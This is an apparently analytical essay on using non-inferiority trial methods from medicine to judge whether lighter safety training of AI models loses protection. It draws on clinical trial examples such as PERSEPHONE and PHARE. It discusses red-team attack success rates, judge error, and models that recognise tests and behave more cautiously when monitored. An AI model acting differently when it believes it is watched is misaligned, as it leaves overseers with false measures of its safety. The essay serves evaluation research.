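To estimate those rates, people have to label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers narrow the interval for a single rate only to 10 points, even with unlimited test prompts. A trial with a margin of 2 or 3 points would need many more labels or a more accurate judge.

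A random sample is also inefficient when harmful answers are rare. If 3% of answers are harmful, 1,000 labelled answers will include about 30 harmful ones. A judge that catches 21 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 70%, but the 95% interval is about 52% to 83%. The developer can find more harmful answers by sampling from prompts likely to produce them. It should not choose the sample by the judge's own verdicts, because that would hide the harmful answers the judge misses.

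The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both arms. Lighter training may change how a model writes in ways that make the judge less accurate on one arm. If the judge still catches 70% of the heavier arm's harmful answers but only 40% of the lighter arm's, the measured rates become 6.95% and 7.45%, so a true loss of 4 points looks like half a point. The developer therefore needs a labelled sample from each arm to estimate the judge's error rates separately.

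### A safety gain that depended on the judge

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The study tested a prompt that tells a model to list the available and missing medical evidence and to avoid a firm diagnosis when the evidence is insufficient. Four models answered the same cases with an ordinary prompt and with this one, giving 1,200 pairs of answers. The measurement problem is the same for safety training, although the study did not involve it.

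As scored by the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, the new prompt reduced unsafe overconfident answers from 49.3% to 24.7%, a fall of 24.7 points before rounding. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same pairs, the fall was only 13.1 points. A developer willing to lose up to 20 points of protection would have to keep the prompt based on the first judge's scores, but might drop it based on the second's.

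The main judge was much stricter than Sonnet. Across 3,534 answers, it rated 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. When doctors reviewed a sample of the disputed answers without knowing the verdicts, they agreed with Sonnet on all 46 that they could judge. In another sample, the main judge flagged all 6 answers that most of the doctors considered unsafe, but it rated only 55% of the safe ones as safe.

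The main judge probably raised more false alarms under the ordinary prompt than under the other, which could explain the larger gain. If false alarms were equally common under both prompts, they would cancel out. Judge error can thus exaggerate a difference as well as shrink it. The main judge's disagreement with Sonnet also varied by model, from about 5 percentage points for Grok 4.3 to 54 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a single correction for all models would have been wrong.

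Human reviewers' ratings also need checking. Afrasyab excluded one doctor's ratings of the disputed answers because that doctor had called 88% of them unsafe, compared with 6% in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them.

### When equal results mean nothing

Even with a perfect judge, two arms can look equal because the test is too easy. Suppose a developer uses blunt requests that almost any model refuses. The heavier arm gives harmful help in 0.3% of cases and the lighter arm in 0.5%, so with enough prompts the lighter arm meets a 2-point margin. But if a version with no safety training would have complied only 1.5% of the time, removing all the safety training would lose only 1.2 points of protection on this test, and the developer could do so and still pass.

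A trial lacks assay sensitivity if it could not have detected a difference between treatments. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, FDA, explains that when two drugs give similar results, both may have worked or neither may have. US rules have required drug companies to address this since 1985. The European regulator EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) adds that poor assay sensitivity makes treatments look more similar than they are, which raises the risk of wrongly declaring non-inferiority but not of wrongly declaring superiority.

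Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an AI example in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, which tested three guardrails, separate filters that screen requests before a model answers. The first model refused most harmful requests on its own. On the harder of two versions of the test, its harmful compliance rate was 6% with no guardrail and between 0% and 4% with each of the three, so the guardrails looked about equally good. A second model had a rate of 60% with no guardrail. One guardrail reduced this to 2%, but the other two left it at 59% and 61%. Those two had done nothing for either model, but this was visible only in the second model's results.

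A test can also be too hard. If an attack succeeds in 95% of attempts against both arms, the results can't show which arm protects better against the weaker attacks that most people would try. Before comparing the arms, the developer should choose prompts that cover a range of difficulty.

### An arm without safety training and a weakened arm

The best way to check assay sensitivity in medicine is to add a third group that receives a placebo. If the standard drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the new trial could detect an effect. EMA calls this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. A developer testing models in a laboratory doesn't have that ethical problem.

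| Extra version | What it checks | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | How much protection there is to lose | Far more harmful answers than the heavier arm |
| Deliberately weakened safety training | Whether the test detects a loss slightly larger than the margin | Fails the non-inferiority test |
| Harmless training in place of safety training | Whether extra training of any kind changes the result | About the same as no safety training |

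The trial needs a version without safety training, but that version is easy to tell apart from the others. If its harmful compliance rate is 80% and the heavier arm's is 3%, the test can detect a large loss of protection, but the developer still doesn't know whether it can detect a rise from 3% to 6%.

A deliberately weakened version of the model serves as a positive control, a case in which researchers know that there is an effect and check that the test finds it. If the non-inferiority margin is 2 points, the developer might cut the safety data until careful human review shows a loss of about 3 points. If the trial's ordinary procedure then finds this version non-inferior, the developer should throw out the test and any favourable result for the lighter arm.

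The experiment by Li and colleagues with 600 to 1,800 safety examples accidentally included something like a positive control. Training on the smallest set led to about 2 points more harmful answers than training on the largest, so the test could detect a loss of that size. That makes the small difference between 1,000 and 1,800 examples more believable, at least for the kinds of request in the test.

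The third version is a placebo that replaces the removed safety examples with the same number of harmless ones. Removing safety examples without replacing them also removes training updates, and a model might behave differently just because it has had less training. The placebo shows how much of the difference comes from the safety content.

### Placebo controls for guardrails and prompts

Zhang and colleagues used controls to measure how much a guardrail contributed to a product's refusals. When a product with a guardrail refuses a request, either the guardrail blocks it or the model itself declines. Most papers report the total, but the researchers counted the guardrail's fixed refusal message separately from the model's own refusals.

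With the same models and set of requests, the same guardrail accounted for 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99% of the refusals, depending on how much of the request it could read. In the 99% case, the evaluators had given it information that it would never have in real use. A results table would normally describe all three cases in the same words.

The researchers also used a decoy, an addition to the prompt unrelated to the request. With no defence in place, the decoy changed the harmful compliance rate by between −4 and 6 points in a check on two models, which could have been chance. With one defence on, the same decoy lowered the rate by 63 points on one of the models. The decoy contained nothing harmful for the defence to detect, so the defence must have been reacting to something else. When the researchers gave the defence only what it would receive in real use, the 63-point benefit fell to 3 points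 and was no longer statistically significant.

Guardrails can hide the difference between two arms in the same way. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and the model complies with 10% of the rest in the heavier arm and 30% in the lighter arm. The complete product then complies with 0.5% and 1.5% of harmful requests, a difference of only 1 percentage point. Comparing complete products may be right for customers today, but the result holds only while the filter keeps working. The developer should also test both arms without the filter and report whether the filter or the model stopped each request.

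### Planting known errors

The judge also needs its own controls. Ghafouri took correct records of AI agents working on medical tasks and made 416 faulty copies, each with a single planted error such as the wrong patient, the wrong dose or a missing laboratory check. Six judge models scored each faulty copy and its original separately, and a judge earned credit only if it flagged the faulty copy more often than the original.

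Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records under one set of instructions, and they couldn't tell these from faulty records with the same final answer. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it received, they flagged only 6% to 8% of correct records and detected most of the planted errors. The benchmark's automatic grader passed all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

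Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields in a form, to serve as placebos. A judge that flags one is reacting to the edit rather than to an error. In a de-escalation trial, a developer can similarly mix known harmful answers and harmless lookalikes into the material the judge scores, then check whether the judge flags enough of the harmful answers and clears enough of the lookalikes. The planted answers should resemble those the two arms produce, because a judge may catch obvious examples and miss the rest.

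### Attackers who adapt

A drug trial without a placebo group relies on the constancy assumption that the standard treatment still works as well as it did when researchers first measured its benefit. *Assessing noninferiority* (2019) notes that researchers often take this for granted and usually lack the data to check it. The assumption can fail if the disease, the patients or the rest of their care has changed.

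The assumption is much weaker for safety training because attackers look for ways around it. Developers also learn from published tests and train their models on similar requests. Both make an old test set easier than the requests a new model will face. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together for the benchmark to separate them well.

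Old tests may overstate protection more for one arm than the other, which is a worse problem than overstating both equally. Suppose the heavier arm complies with 1.0% of requests in an old set and the lighter arm with 1.3%. On new attacks, the rates might be 8% and 15%, because the extra safety examples helped the heavier arm deal with unfamiliar requests. The lighter arm would seem safe to use based on the old test, even though its compliance rate on new attacks is 7 percentage points higher.

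Both arms therefore need fresh red-teaming with equal funding, equally skilled testers, the same access to the model, and the same number of testers, hours, and attempts. The testers shouldn't know which arm they are working on, and half should start with each, since they will improve with practice. If they find a weakness in one arm, they should test the other for it too. A developer that red-teams only the heavier arm and reuses the findings on the lighter one will miss weaknesses that only the lighter arm has.

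The number of attempts has a large effect on the result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| Attempts per request | Heavier arm ($p$ = 1%) | Lighter arm ($p$ = 2%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23.3 points |

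The lighter arm might meet a 2-point margin with one attempt and fail badly with ten. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers will flag at least one of ten harmless answers about 40% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks based on repeated sampling owed a disproportionate share of their apparent success to such errors. Human reviewers should therefore confirm the red team's successes before the developer counts them.

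Evaluators should also run the new attacks on the version without safety training. If that version does no worse than the heavier arm, the established training no longer protects against those attacks, so a match between the lighter and heavier arms would not show that the lighter training protects against them.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave more cautiously if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the models in both arms recognise 80% of the harmful prompts as tests and refuse all of those, but behave normally on the rest. True harmful compliance rates of 3% and 7% would then be measured as 0.6% and 1.4%, so a 4-point loss of protection would appear as 0.8 points. A better judge would not correct this error, because the recorded answers really are refusals.

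The bias could also favour the heavier arm. If heavier training makes a model better at recognising the style of a safety test, that arm will look safer than it is in ordinary use. Researchers have compared how models behave when monitored and unmonitored. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that claims about test awareness depend on the exact conditions and scoring, so a result from one model may not apply to another.

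A developer can reduce the problem by basing its prompts on real conversations, which are less likely to look like a benchmark. It can also write each request twice, once in the style of a known test and once in the style of an ordinary user, and compare each arm's answers to the two versions. If the gap between those answers is larger in one arm than the other, the main comparison is unreliable. Equal gaps are reassuring but don't prove that neither model recognised the natural version as a test.

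### Protection that fades after further training

A model can also lose protection after the trial if a developer or customer fine-tunes it for a particular job, as happened in Guan and colleagues' experiment.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, studied this in medicine. They fine-tuned two open models that had already had safety training, each on different mixtures of medical data, using the same number of training steps for every version of a model. The table shows the share of answers that a judge rated safe on a test of risks to patients.

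| Share of safety-focused medical data | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 78.5% |
| 100% | 74.7% | 86.3% |

The data without a safety focus came from an online medical advice service, and nobody had screened it for this purpose. A language model rated only 28% of the replies in the full collection as relatively safe. A customer could easily use data like this without meaning to weaken the model. The judge in the main test agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample of answers. This is reasonably good, but the remaining errors could hide a small difference between two arms.

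The amount of protection left also depended on the model. After fine-tuning on the same unscreened data, Qwen3 gave safe answers nearly twice as often as Llama 3.1. The heavier and lighter arms of a single model could also keep different amounts of protection, even if they performed equally well before fine-tuning.

To check whether the protection survives fine-tuning, the developer can fine-tune both arms on the same few ordinary datasets, with the same settings, and repeat the protection test with the same margin. A lighter arm that passes the first test and fails the second might still be suitable for a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, but it would be a poor choice for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

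## Setting the margin: how much lost protection is acceptable

The result of a non-inferiority trial depends on the margin as much as on the data, since the same data can pass with a margin of 3 percentage points and fail with a margin of 2. Medical regulators have a standard method for choosing the margin, but it is far too lenient for safety training because safety training has such a large effect.

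### The regulators' method

FDA's 2016 guidance uses two quantities, M1 and M2. M1 is the entire effect of the standard drug compared with a placebo. No margin can be larger than M1, because a new drug that falls short of the standard by that much might have no effect. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept, and it normally becomes the trial's margin.

Most non-inferiority trials have no placebo group, so researchers estimate M1 from older trials that had one. They pool the results, calculate a 95% confidence interval for the standard drug's effect and use the end nearest zero. ICH E10, an international guideline that FDA also publishes, limits the margin to the smallest effect that researchers can rely on the drug to have in the new trial.

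One of FDA's examples is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In placebo-controlled trials it reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points, which became M1. Any replacement had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial of a newer drug, reteplase, ruled out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase, and FDA approved reteplase.

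There is no statistical reason to choose half. According to FDA, large heart trials rarely require a new drug to keep more than half of the existing drug's benefit, because a stricter requirement would need too many patients. *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials* describes 50% as a convention and notes that some researchers want a higher figure. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* (2026) still gives at least 50% as typical for new trials in cystic fibrosis.

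A developer has two advantages over a drug company. It can put a version without safety training in the same trial and measure M1 directly, and it can add prompts much more cheaply than a hospital can add patients. These advantages remove most of the practical reason for stopping at half.

EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to M2 altogether in its comments on FDA's 2010 draft. It called the choice of fraction subjective and often poorly understood, and preferred to require only that a new drug have some effect, as in a placebo-controlled trial. This is reasonable for drug approval, since a weaker drug may still be useful to some patients. That requirement doesn't help with de-escalation, because lighter safety training will almost certainly provide some protection and the developer needs to know how much is lost.

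### Why a large effect makes the method too lenient

Suppose a model without safety training complies with 60% of harmful requests and the heavier arm complies with 4%. The measured effect is 56 points, but a cautious developer assumes the true effect is at least 50 points and uses 50 as M1. Preserving half of M1 gives a margin of 25 points. A lighter arm that truly complies with almost 29% of harmful requests would then be acceptable, although it complies about seven times as often as the heavier arm.

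With 2,000 harmful prompts per arm, the heavier arm would produce about 80 harmful answers, and the lighter arm could produce 536 and still pass. Even if the developer required the lighter training to preserve 90% of the effect, the margin would be 5 points, which would allow the rate of harmful answers to more than double.

The method gave a sensible answer for streptokinase because the drug's effect was small, so half of it was small too. FDA says that a stricter M2 may be necessary when the standard drug does much better than no treatment. EMA's 2025 draft states more directly that a large effect compared with placebo does not make a large loss acceptable.

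*Transitioning to active-controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy of medications* describes a trial that compared ximelagatran, a newer drug, with warfarin, which prevents strokes. Warfarin works so well that M1 was a risk ratio of 1.9. With M1 as the margin, ximelagatran could have passed even if patients taking it had substantially more strokes than patients taking warfarin.

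The margin also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In percentage points, preserving half of the fall from 60% to 4% allows a rate of 32%. Researchers who study the time until an event usually work with logarithms, which treat equal ratios as equal steps. On that scale the halfway point is 15.5%, because 60 is about 3.9 times 15.5, and 15.5 is about 3.9 times 4. Both margins preserve half the effect, but the first permits about twice as much harmful help as the second.

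M1 is still useful as an upper limit. Before the trial begins, a margin larger than M1 is a sign that the test is too easy.

For M2, EMA wants researchers to explain why patients could accept the loss. It recommends checking which differences were considered important or unimportant in earlier trials, and consulting experts or patient representatives. A developer could similarly review its own past decisions. If it once delayed a release because harmful compliance had risen by 1 point, it would struggle to defend a margin of 2 points. If no feasible trial could rule out a difference that matters, EMA says researchers should admit this rather than pick a margin just because they can meet it.

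### A margin based on consequences

A better starting point is to compare what people gain from lighter training with what they lose. They gain when the model answers harmless requests that it would otherwise have refused, and they lose when it gives extra harmful answers. The two balance when the loss of protection is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{harmless requests} \times \text{fall in over-refusal} \times \text{value of each answer}}{\text{harmful requests} \times \text{cost of each harmful answer}}$$

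Suppose a service receives 990,000 harmless requests and 10,000 harmful ones, and lighter training cuts over-refusal by 5 percentage points. The model then answers 49,500 harmless requests that it would otherwise have refused. If one harmful answer is as bad as 500 unnecessary refusals, this benefit offsets 99 extra harmful answers. That is about 1% of the harmful requests, so the margin is about 1 percentage point.

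If one harmful answer is as bad as 50,000 unnecessary refusals, the same benefit offsets only one extra harmful answer, and the margin shrinks to about 0.01 points. A margin set at the break-even point would allow the developer to change the training for no overall gain, so the margin should be smaller still.

Choosing a ratio of 500 or 50,000 is a value judgement, although facts can inform it. Suppose an unnecessary refusal wastes 10 cents' worth of a user's time. A ratio of 500 then values the average harmful answer at $50. If only 1 in 1,000 harmful answers leads to harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened, each case of real harm is valued at $50,000, about the loss from a serious fraud. A ratio of 50,000 raises this to $5 million, which is within the range governments use to value preventing a death. Researchers can study how often harmful answers lead to harm, but they can't determine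 by experiment how much wasted time is as bad as a death.

The damage from lost protection varies so much that one margin can't cover every type of harm. The table divides the 10,000 harmful requests into three invented groups and gives each a third of the benefit, or 16,500 answered requests.

| Type of request | Number | Refusals as bad as one harmful answer | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
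| Insults and crude content | 8,000 | 50 | 4.1 |
| Fraud | 1,900 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

The developer has to divide the benefit between the groups, because using all 49,500 answers to calculate each margin would count the same benefit three times. To meet the margin for weapons, the lighter arm would need to answer roughly 22,000 weapons prompts without giving a harmful answer. Most developers would do better to keep the heavier training for weapons and test lighter training on the rest.

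Using the wrong figure for over-refusal can also make the margin much too large. The correct figure is the fall in over-refusal across all harmless requests, not just those that look dangerous. In the earlier example, where 1% of harmless requests look dangerous, the fall was 0.16 points across all harmless requests and 16 points among those that look dangerous. With a cost ratio of 500, the correct margin is about 0.03 points, but a developer who put 16 points into the formula would get 3.2 points.

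FDA and EMA disagree about whether a new drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. FDA allows a wider margin (M2) if the drug has fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. EMA's draft doesn't allow this for an advantage that is only assumed, but regulators can consider a proven advantage when they weigh the results.

EMA's caution applies here. Suppose a developer expects over-refusal to fall by 5 points and sets the margin at 1 point, but the trial finds a fall of only 2 points. The break-even loss is then 0.4 points, so a lighter arm that really loses 0.8 points of protection could pass both halves of the trial and still leave people worse off overall. The developer can avoid this by requiring the whole confidence interval for the fall in over-refusal to be above the figure it used in the formula, not just above zero.

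The number of harmful requests can change too. If people learn that the new model is easier to misuse and harmful requests triple to 30,000, 99 extra harmful answers correspond to a margin of only a third of a percentage point. A margin estimated from past traffic is therefore likely to be too generous for a model that becomes known for its leniency.

### Two trials of the same drug with opposite conclusions

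Two breast cancer trials, PERSEPHONE in Britain and PHARE in France, show how much can depend on the margin. Both compared 12 months of trastuzumab with 6. Trastuzumab, a drug for tumours with high levels of the HER2 protein, helps to prevent relapses but can damage the heart. The usual course lasts 12 months, a length that the original investigators chose arbitrarily, according to Earl, Hiller and colleagues, who ran PERSEPHONE (*6 versus 12 months of adjuvant trastuzumab for HER2-positive early breast cancer*, 2019).

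The main outcome was disease-free survival, the share of patients alive without a relapse. A hazard ratio above 1 means patients on the shorter course did worse.

| | PERSEPHONE | PHARE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,089 | 3,380 |
| Largest acceptable loss of disease-free survival | 3 points | 2 points |
| Limit for the hazard ratio | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| Hazard ratio | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Confidence interval | 0.93 to 1.24 (90%) | 0.93 to 1.25 (95%) |
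| Result | Non-inferior | Non-inferiority not shown |

Although the two trials found almost the same difference, PERSEPHONE's investigators concluded that doctors could consider the shorter course, while PHARE's concluded that 12 months should remain the standard. Cancer Today reported PHARE's conclusion from the conference where its investigators presented the final results in December 2018.

Pondé, Gelber and Piccart (2019), in *PERSEPHONE*, trace the disagreement to the margins. The British team expected 80% of patients on the 12-month course to be alive without a relapse after four years. A fall of 3 points, to 77%, would have meant a hazard ratio of 1.17, or a 17% relative increase in risk. The actual figure was 89.8%. A 3-point fall from there means a hazard ratio of 1.32, so the same margin allowed nearly twice the relative increase in risk.

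PERSEPHONE and PHARE would have swapped conclusions if they had swapped limits. PERSEPHONE also used a 90% interval, which makes a limit easier to meet than PHARE's 95% interval does, but this didn't decide the result. By a rough calculation, a 95% interval for PERSEPHONE would have reached 1.27, still below its limit, and a 90% interval for PHARE would have reached 1.22, still above its limit.

The British investigators planned from the start to calculate the limit from the survival rate they observed, so they didn't move it to get the answer they wanted. There is also a good case for setting the margin in percentage points. For a patient deciding how long to take a drug, 3 extra relapses per 100 people is the same added risk whether the starting figure is 10 or 20.

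The case against it is that the result may not apply to patients at higher risk. *How I treat HER2-positive early breast cancer* points out that PERSEPHONE's patients were at much lower risk than those in the earlier large trials of the drug. If shorter treatment raised the risk of relapse by 30%, it would cause about 3 more relapses per 100 patients in PERSEPHONE but many more in a higher-risk group. Pondé and colleagues therefore thought that 6 months might suit some lower-risk patients but not those at high risk.

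The shorter course clearly reduced side effects. In PERSEPHONE, 3% of patients on the shorter course stopped treatment early because of heart problems, compared with 8% on the longer course, and 19% had severe side effects, compared with 24%. Someone who gives these benefits a lot of weight can reasonably accept PERSEPHONE's margin, while someone who mainly fears a relapse can reasonably prefer PHARE's.

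A safety-training trial could have the same problem. Suppose a developer expects a harmful compliance rate of 10% in the heavier arm and sets a margin of 2 points, which allows harmful answers to increase by a fifth. If the heavier arm's rate turns out to be 1%, the same margin allows them to triple.

On the test, 2 extra harmful answers per 100 requests is the same loss in both cases. But real attackers may use harder methods than those in the test. FDA notes that ratios are often more stable than differences when the background risk changes. If harder attacks succeed against the heavier arm 10% of the time, and the lighter arm also fails three times as often on them, the lighter arm will fail 30% of the time. The developer should therefore limit both the difference and the ratio, and decide in advance what to do if the heavier arm's failure rate is far from the expected rate.

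### How medical researchers justify their margins

Margins vary widely even within one field. McCrorie and colleagues found 27 trials of less surgery or radiotherapy for breast cancer that reported a margin. The margins ranged from 1.25% to 10%, with a median of 3.6%. They were no stricter in trials that measured survival than in those that measured recurrence near the original tumour, which doctors can often treat. The FDA advises stricter margins when a failure can't be reversed.

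Research teams explained how they had chosen a margin or an acceptable level of risk in only 21 of the 97 studies in the review. In eleven of those, they relied on published work or earlier trials, and in six they decided alone. They mentioned patient advocates in only four.

Totton, Julious and colleagues (2024) found larger margins in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, which covered 114 trials across medicine. Among trials with a margin in percentage points, the median was 8 and the range was 0.5 to 37. About 54% of the trials justified their margin, 21% did not, and the rest had too little documentation to tell. Guidelines recommend giving both a clinical and a statistical reason, but only 6 of the 62 justifications included both.

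Practice seems to be improving. *Non-Inferiority Trials* (Sengul, Escobar and colleagues, 2024) compared 316 trials published in 2014 with 507 from 2019. The share that explained the margin rose from 37% to 57%, and the share that took patients' values into account rose from 0.3% to 21%. Even so, more than two-fifths of the 2019 trials didn't explain the margin, although it decided the result. In both years, nearly four-fifths of the trials concluded that the new treatment was non-inferior. Many of those treatments were probably good, but when a trial doesn't explain its margin, readers can't rule out that the margin was generous.

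Copying a margin from an earlier trial is a common shortcut, and 13 of the 62 justifications in Totton and colleagues' review referred to previous non-inferiority trials. Reusing a margin makes results easier to compare, but if the first team chose it for convenience, later teams that copy it have no better justification.

### Margins in AI studies

AI researchers have fewer precedents of their own, and some have borrowed from medicine. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* tests whether a detector of AI-generated speech is equally accurate for different speakers and subjects. It uses a margin of 2 percentage points either way and defends this by comparison with three clinical trials. The margins were 3.5 points in a trial concerning dangerous blood clots, 8 points in the CAP-IT antibiotic trial, and 12 points in a trial comparing HIV drugs.

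The acceptable loss depends on how much harm a failure does and how common failures are, so a margin of 2 points isn't strict just because it is smaller than all three. It is larger than this detector's entire error rate, which is only 1.7%.

The detector was 98.7% accurate for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% accurate for those from the west. The interval for the difference ran from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the difference is probably real, but the paper counts the two groups as equivalent because it is under 2 points. The error rate, however, was about three-quarters higher for western speakers, at 2.3% compared with 1.3%. Men's voices also had a higher error rate than women's, at 2.1% compared with 1.3%, and the paper counts those groups as equivalent too.

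The paper's other defence is that random halves of smaller samples sometimes fail the 2-point test by chance alone. That shows that passing requires a fairly large sample, but a 2-point difference could still be harmful. *Safety Under Scaffolding* justifies its 2-point margin better, by tying it to decisions about releasing a model.

Setting a margin after the results are known is worse than borrowing one. The experiment by Li and colleagues with 600 to 1,800 safety examples was not a non-inferiority trial, so anyone who sets a margin for it now can already see the data. With a margin of 1 point, 1,000 examples are enough to match the protection of 1,800. With 2 points, 800 are enough, and with 3 points, 600 are. All three margins sound reasonable. EMA strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after a trial.

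A study without a margin can still report the tightest one its data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models could tell that a researcher had altered their internal computation. The models' answers correctly separated altered runs from unaltered ones about 50.07% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper similarly reported that the data ruled out an advantage of more than 0.15 points, rather than reporting only "no significant difference". A model trained for the task scored almost 100%, which shows that the test could detect the ability.

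The tightest margin that lighter safety training can be shown to meet is the upper confidence limit for lost protection. If the interval runs from −0.6 to 1.6 points, the developer can say the data rule out a loss of more than 1.6 points. Customers who would accept a loss that large can then adopt the lighter model, and others can refuse it.

This is more informative than a pass or fail, and some statisticians would drop fixed margins altogether. But it doesn't establish whether 1.6 points is acceptable. EMA also warns that drawing conclusions from the observed interval amounts to testing one smaller margin after another, which can raise the risk of false positives if the trial then tests other outcomes. A developer can avoid both problems by fixing a margin in advance, using it for the decision and also publishing the full interval.

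### Who should decide

PERSEPHONE's investigators agreed on their 3-point margin with a patient and public involvement group before the trial began. A patient who takes the shorter course accepts a possibly higher risk of relapse to protect her heart, and she can refuse if she thinks the tradeoff is bad. Stacey Tinianov, a patient advocate, told Cancer Today that patients need to work out their own definition of quality of life.

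Many of the people at risk from a less protected model have no such choice. When a model refuses fewer requests, its users get more help and the developer gets happier customers. But a person defrauded with the model's help may never have used it and was not asked to accept the risk.

Infectious disease is a closer medical parallel, because a weak treatment can harm people other than the patient. FDA's guidance repeats a 1995 US policy statement that a new therapy must be as effective as existing ones in certain cases, including life-threatening diseases and contagious illnesses with serious consequences for other people. The policy applies even if a patient would accept a weaker drug in return for some other benefit.

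The acceptable margin should therefore depend partly on who would be harmed. An adult who asks about the risks of a dangerous sport is mostly risking their own safety, so a wider margin is easier to defend. Requests about self-harm are different, because a person in crisis may not be able to make a considered choice. For fraud, stalking or weapons, the user's consent is irrelevant because the harm would fall on other people.

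Giving potential victims a veto would not be fair either, because over-refusal can also hurt third parties. If a model refuses to help a hospital's security team fix a weakness, patients' records stay exposed. A complete calculation would count preventing that harm as part of the value of answering harmless requests.

A deeper objection to the formula is that it lets many small benefits outweigh a death. Suppose a service handles 100 million harmless requests a day, and lighter training cuts over-refusal by 5 percentage points, so the model answers 5 million more of them. If the developer treats one death as equal to 50 million unnecessary refusals, the formula would allow an extra death every ten days. Some people will conclude that 50 million is far too low, but raising it won't satisfy those who think no amount of convenience can justify a stranger's death.

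Societies accept some risk of death for convenience, for instance when they set speed limits, so an absolute ban on such trade-offs is hard to defend. But elected governments usually make those decisions, and the people at risk can vote. A developer has no similar authority. It also has a financial interest in a low cost ratio, since it earns money from satisfied users and pays for only part of the harm.

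Dividing the work is probably the most defensible arrangement. Specialists in fraud or biosecurity can estimate how often a harmful answer leads to harm and how bad it would be. A panel with members from outside the company, including people who have suffered these kinds of harm, can choose the cost ratio. For harms that could kill large numbers of people, a government body should set the limit.

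A panel can't get consent from everyone at risk, and its members may reasonably disagree by a factor of 100, with one choosing 500 and another 50,000. The developer should publish the ratio and the estimates behind it before the trial, so that outsiders who disagree can put their own numbers into the formula and see whether the lighter arm would still pass.

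## The statistical test and how many prompts and training runs it needs

Once the developer has chosen a margin, it can calculate how many prompts the trial needs. It also has to decide how many times to train each version, because extra prompts can't make up for too few training runs.

### The basic calculation

If each arm answers its own random set of harmful prompts, the number of prompts per arm is

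$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_H(1-p_H) + p_L(1-p_L)\,]}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the harmful compliance rates the developer expects, and Δ is the margin. $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 if the developer accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a lighter arm whose loss of protection equals the margin. $z_\beta$ is 1.28 if the developer wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing a lighter arm that protects exactly as well as the heavier one.

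With both rates at 4% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the developer needs about 2,020 prompts per arm. With a margin of 1 point it needs about 8,070, because halving the margin quadruples the number.

Researchers conventionally assume that the two options work equally well, as *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains, but lighter training may well protect slightly worse. If the developer expects a loss of $\delta$, it should replace $\Delta^2$ with $(\Delta - \delta)^2$. *The safety and efficacy of Houtou Jianweiling tablet* describes a trial of a stomach medicine that used this formula. The investigators allowed a margin of 15 points, expected the tablet to work 1 point less often than the standard treatment, and calculated that they needed 99 patients per group before allowing for dropouts.

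The table shows what a small true loss does to the AI example with a 2-point margin and a heavier arm at 4%.

| True rate in the lighter arm | Prompts per arm for 90% power | Chance of passing with 2,020 prompts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 2,020 | 90% |
| 4.5% | 3,800 | 66% |
| 5.0% | 9,030 | 33% |

A lighter arm at 5% is well within the margin, but it would still fail about two trials in three with 2,020 prompts. A developer that expects some loss should allow for that loss when sizing the trial, or the trial will probably be wasted.

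The formula is an approximation, and *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* warns that it assumes rates are not close to 0% or 100%. The statistical program *artbin* uses a more careful test. In one example with 90% survival in both groups and a 5-point margin, it gives 457 patients per group, compared with 445 from the simple formula. The gap can be larger for very low rates, so the developer should check its sample size by simulating the trial. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a simulation that accounts for some prompts being hard for both models.

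### Giving both arms the same prompts

The developer can save a lot of work by giving both arms the same prompts. The number it needs then depends on how often the arms disagree, meaning that one gives harmful help and the other doesn't. If $\psi$ is the share of prompts on which they disagree, and the true rates are equal, then

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\psi}{\Delta^2}$$

If the arms disagree on 3% of prompts, about 790 prompts are enough for a 2-point margin. If each arm failed on 4% of prompts and the failures were independent, the arms would disagree on about 7.7%, and the formula would again give 2,020 prompts.

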